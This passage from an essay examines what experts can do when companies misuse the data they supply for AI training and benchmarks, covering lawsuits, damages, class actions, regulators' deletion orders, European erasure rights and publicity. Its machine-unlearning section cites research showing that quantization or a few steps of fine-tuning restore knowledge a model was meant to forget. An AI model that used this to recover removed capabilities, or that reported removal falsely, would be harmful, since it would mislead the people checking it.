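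The contract claim is the most useful one for experts. Lovo objected that a promise with no end date needs a signed document. Oetken answered that chat messages can serve as the document and a screen name as the signature, though he left the decision for later. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers of voice recordings fairly broad rights, but he found it plausible that the chats had narrowed them. An expert who asks "Will anyone train on this?" before she delivers her work, is told no, and saves the reply may therefore have an enforceable promise. She should first check whether her contract has a clause cancelling any promise made outside it.

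The other successful claims would help her less. New York protects a person's voice because it can identify her, which a physician's rubric cannot do. The consumer protection claim rested on what Lovo told its subscribers, who could themselves break New York law by using the clones. What Lovo told the actors did not support the claim, because they were selling to Lovo and were not its consumers. A mathematician's objection to the training of a chatbot creates no similar risk for a company that uses it.

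The actors' fraud claim failed under New York law. They said that Lovo had never meant to keep its promises, but New York treats an insincere promise about the contract's own terms as a breach of contract, not fraud. Its fraud law also compensates people only for what they lost, not for what they might have earned had they known the truth. California allows fraud claims over promises that someone never intended to keep. Even in New York, a recruiter who says the client is a university when it is an arms company has lied about a present fact, which can be fraud, though the expert would still have to show a loss.

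The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 to revive the training claim, and Lovo again moved to dismiss it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The court was due to hear that motion on 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company and blocks anyone from collecting on an earlier judgment.

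Oetken paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had sued on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo had advertised that it built its software from "1000s of voices". If 1,000 people had valid claims, Lovo's assets minus those liabilities would come to about $227 each, before any fees. The trustee might also sell Lovo's software to someone who never promised the actors anything.

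Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, got further against TikTok, a richer company. In 2018 she recorded about 10,000 sentences for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese state-backed research body, to use in translations. She later heard what sounded like her voice reading captions on TikTok, some of them obscene. The Financial Gazette's *Actor sues TikTok for using her voice in viral tool* reports that she had not allowed anyone to resell the recordings or use them for anything else. How TikTok might have obtained them never became public.

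Standing sued in May 2021, and TikTok switched to a different voice the same month. The two sides later settled. According to Daily Dot, her lawyer said TikTok had agreed to license her voice but could choose whether to use it. He would not disclose what TikTok paid, and the company never admitted using her recordings. Standing had some advantages that most contributors lack, since millions of people had heard the voice and TikTok could replace it without rebuilding its app.

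### What one item is worth in court

Contract damages aim to put someone where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A mathematician who sold a problem for testing only has already received her fee, so she has to show what else she lost. One measure is what the developer would have paid for permission to train on it. If that permission would have doubled the price, a mathematician paid $300 to $1,000 for a problem has lost another $300 to $1,000. Courts rarely award damages for her distress at having helped a project she dislikes.

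In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, even if it wins. Filing a civil complaint in federal court cost $405 in 2025, as a docket entry in Habeas Dockets' *Chatwani v. Noem* (2025) shows. That is already more than the cheapest FrontierMath problems earned their authors. A contract claim this small would normally go to a state court, where fees are often similar. Suppose the mathematician's lawyer works 50 hours at $400 an hour, which is modest for a contested case, and filing costs another $400. Her expected gain is

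p × D − C

where p is her chance of winning, D is the damages and C is her costs, here $20,400. With an even chance of winning, she can expect the following:

| What the developer misused | Damages if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One $300 problem | $300 | −$20,250 |
| One $1,000 problem | $1,000 | −$19,900 |
| Twenty $1,000 problems | $20,000 | −$10,400 |
| Twenty $1,000 problems, with agreed damages of $5,000 each | $100,000 | +$29,600 |

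Agreed damages are a sum that the contract fixes in advance for a breach. US courts enforce them if the sum was a reasonable estimate when the parties signed, but not if it is a penalty. Agreed damages suit use restrictions because the loss is hard to calculate. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive access to a task, so $5,000 wouldn't be an absurd sum for breaching a use restriction on a $1,000 problem.

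That would still not cover the cost of a lawsuit over one problem. The contract could also make the developer pay her legal costs if she wins, but in California such a clause works in both directions, so she would owe the developer's costs if she lost. With agreed damages of $5,000 and an even chance of winning, she would lose $7,700 on average. If her chance were 90 percent, perhaps because an engineer will testify, she would gain about $2,500 on average.

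Small claims court is cheaper than an ordinary lawsuit. In California, individuals can claim up to $12,500 there, and people appear without lawyers. But a contributor can't demand the developer's internal records as she could in an ordinary lawsuit, so she needs her proof beforehand.

Copyright law provides statutory damages, which, like agreed damages, don't require proof of a loss. An owner who registers a work before someone infringes it can ask for between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Lehrman and Sage registered their recordings years after Lovo began using them. Experts who have assigned their copyright can't claim these damages.

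### Suing together

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If an intermediary broke one promise to 30,000 contributors and each lost $1,000, their losses would total $30 million. A law firm might well take that case for a third of the proceeds. Contributors would pay nothing in advance, and each would receive about $667 if they recovered the full amount. If the case instead involved 300 mathematics problems, with a loss of $1,000 on each, the firm's share would be $100,000, which may not cover the cost of its work.

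The contributors must also have much the same claim, which is easy to show with a standard contract. If each person relied on different chat messages, as Lehrman and Sage did, the court may decide it has to examine every conversation separately.

Many platforms prevent class actions by requiring each worker to bring any dispute alone before a private arbitrator, and the US Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld such clauses. A contributor who lost $1,000 must then weigh that loss against the cost of pursuing a claim alone, although arbitration can be quicker than going to court and the company often pays most of the fees.

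Those fees can give workers some leverage if enough of them file at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers one by one, as its contract required, which meant around $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. Companies have since rewritten their clauses to handle such claims in batches. An expert with a choice of platforms has reason to prefer one that lets her go to court or join a group claim.

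A union can sue over a single agreement that covers all its members. The American Federation of Musicians did so after Universal and Warner licensed recordings to two AI companies, alleging that the labels broke a collective agreement by not paying the musicians (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). Few contributors to AI data have such an agreement, but a professional society could negotiate one for a benchmark and keep the right to enforce it.

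### Orders to stop

A court can order a developer to stop using the data. Before granting such an injunction, it considers whether money would be an adequate remedy and weighs the harm to each side and to the public.

The virologist's chances depend on when she finds out about the breach. If Company A plans to start training next month, it can easily comply with an order to leave out 20 questions. Once the model is in use, she is very unlikely to persuade a judge to withdraw it from millions of people over those questions. The judge might still order the company to delete its copies of the questions, stop passing them on and keep them out of later training.

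The contract can improve her chances by stating that a breach would cause harm that money can't repair. Courts give such statements some weight but don't have to accept them. It would help her more if Company A notified her before using the questions for anything new, because she could then go to court in time.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. It first did this in 2019 in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the order, quoted in Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms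 developed in whole or in part using" the wrongly collected data.

Because of the words "in part", a developer could lose a model that took years to build over one tainted dataset, which is a much greater threat than a $1,000 claim. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other regulators and private litigants have begun to seek the same remedy. But most FTC orders come from settlements, and Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the agency can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not grant.

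The FTC has also become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid, a dating site that had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy, so it resembles a breach of a use restriction. The settlement forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles data but requires neither payment nor deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" but kept all options open.

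Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). By then it had held the photos for 12 years, and models from 2014 would have been worth little.

A contributor can complain to the FTC but can't make it act, and she can't sue under the law it enforces. The agency sometimes protects platform workers. In 2021, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million over tips it had kept from its delivery drivers. The FTC would probably take an interest in AI data only if there were a similar pattern, with thousands of people misled about how their work was used.

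### European rights to erasure

Europeans have a right to deletion that doesn't depend on a regulator choosing their case. Under the GDPR, they can have their personal data erased if a company used it unlawfully, or if they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advised that these regulators could order a company to delete a model it had developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

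These rights could have helped Lehrman if he had lived in Paris, because a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. They do much less for a mathematician who wrote a problem about rational points on a curve, because the problem contains no information about her. The intermediary's record that she wrote it is personal data, but if she has that record erased, the problem stays in the dataset with nothing to connect it to her.

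Under the 2017 ruling, a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions are not. This weakens the claim of people who write benchmarks, since they mostly write questions. A physician who ranks chatbot answers has a better argument that the rankings are personal data, because the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that people's opinions are closely linked to them. But the court also held that data with a code in place of a name may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person. The physician's rankings could therefore be personal data when the intermediary holds them but not when the developer does.

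Withdrawing consent also has no effect if the company never relied on consent. An intermediary may say that it needs the data to perform its contract with the expert, or that it has a legitimate interest in using it. She can challenge this, but a general right to take back her questions would have to come from her contract, not data protection law.

### Removing data from a trained model

Because training on an expert's questions adjusts the same parameters as everything else, the sure way to remove them is to train the model again without them. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a cheaper version:

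1. Divide the training data into separate parts, say 20.
2. Train one model on each part, and combine the models' answers.
3. To delete an item, retrain only the model that learned from it.

This cuts the cost to about a twentieth, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. A large language model would lose too much ability that way.

Expert data can be easier to remove than other training data because developers often add it late, after a model has learned from general text. A developer that kept a copy of the model from before that point can repeat only the later stages, without the expert's data. This is much cheaper than retraining from the beginning, though the developer also has to repeat the safety tests.

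Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. Training normally reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training text. A simple unlearning method raises the loss on the data the model should forget and keeps it low on the rest, by minimising

L(data to keep) − λ × L(data to forget)

where L is the loss and λ sets how strongly the method pushes the model to forget. This takes far less computing than retraining. The danger is that the model stops showing what it learned without losing it.

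Research suggests that models often retain knowledge after unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That rose to 83 percent when the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding reversed many of the changes. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of further training.

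Developers also can't count on later training to remove the data's effect. In Banaei and colleagues' 2026 experiment, most of the average effect remained after such training.

Leaving the data out from the beginning works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, the filtering removed a whole subject, while a contributor usually asks a developer to remove a few items.

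The virologist would gain little in practice even if the company could perfectly remove her data's influence from the model. A model retrained without her 20 questions would probably do just as well at virology, because it would still learn from thousands of similar tasks. Removal may still matter to her if she objects to having taken part at all, but she could hardly check it from outside the company. She could more realistically obtain written confirmation that the company has deleted her files and will leave them out of its next model, and an auditor can check that.

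### Bad publicity

Companies have often reacted faster to criticism than to courts. Epoch apologised within days of the complaints about FrontierMath, and told the next group of mathematicians about OpenAI before they took part. Clarifai deleted its models without being ordered to. TikTok replaced Standing's voice within weeks, though it faced a lawsuit as well as publicity. Lehrman and Sage waited 14 months for the first major ruling in their lawsuit against Lovo, which went bankrupt ten months later.

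Reputational pressure works best against an organisation that depends on the people it has offended. Epoch can't easily replace research mathematicians, and they talk to each other. An intermediary with millions of experts in its network can lose a hundred with little effect. A developer is at even less risk if contributors never learn its name. Journalists are also more likely to cover the misuse of a voice widely heard on TikTok than the misuse of a rubric about chest pain.

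A contributor who goes public may break her own confidentiality agreement, and if she has the facts wrong, the company may sue her for defamation. Publicity also doesn't compensate her. But if she has only one or two items at stake, publicity is more likely than a lawsuit to change what the company does, especially if she has good evidence and colleagues who will refuse the next project. The law offers more when thousands of people share a claim or the contract specifies the damages.

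A contract could make publicity less risky for contributors by letting them speak about a proven breach without revealing the questions. It could also require the company to notify everyone whose work it misused.
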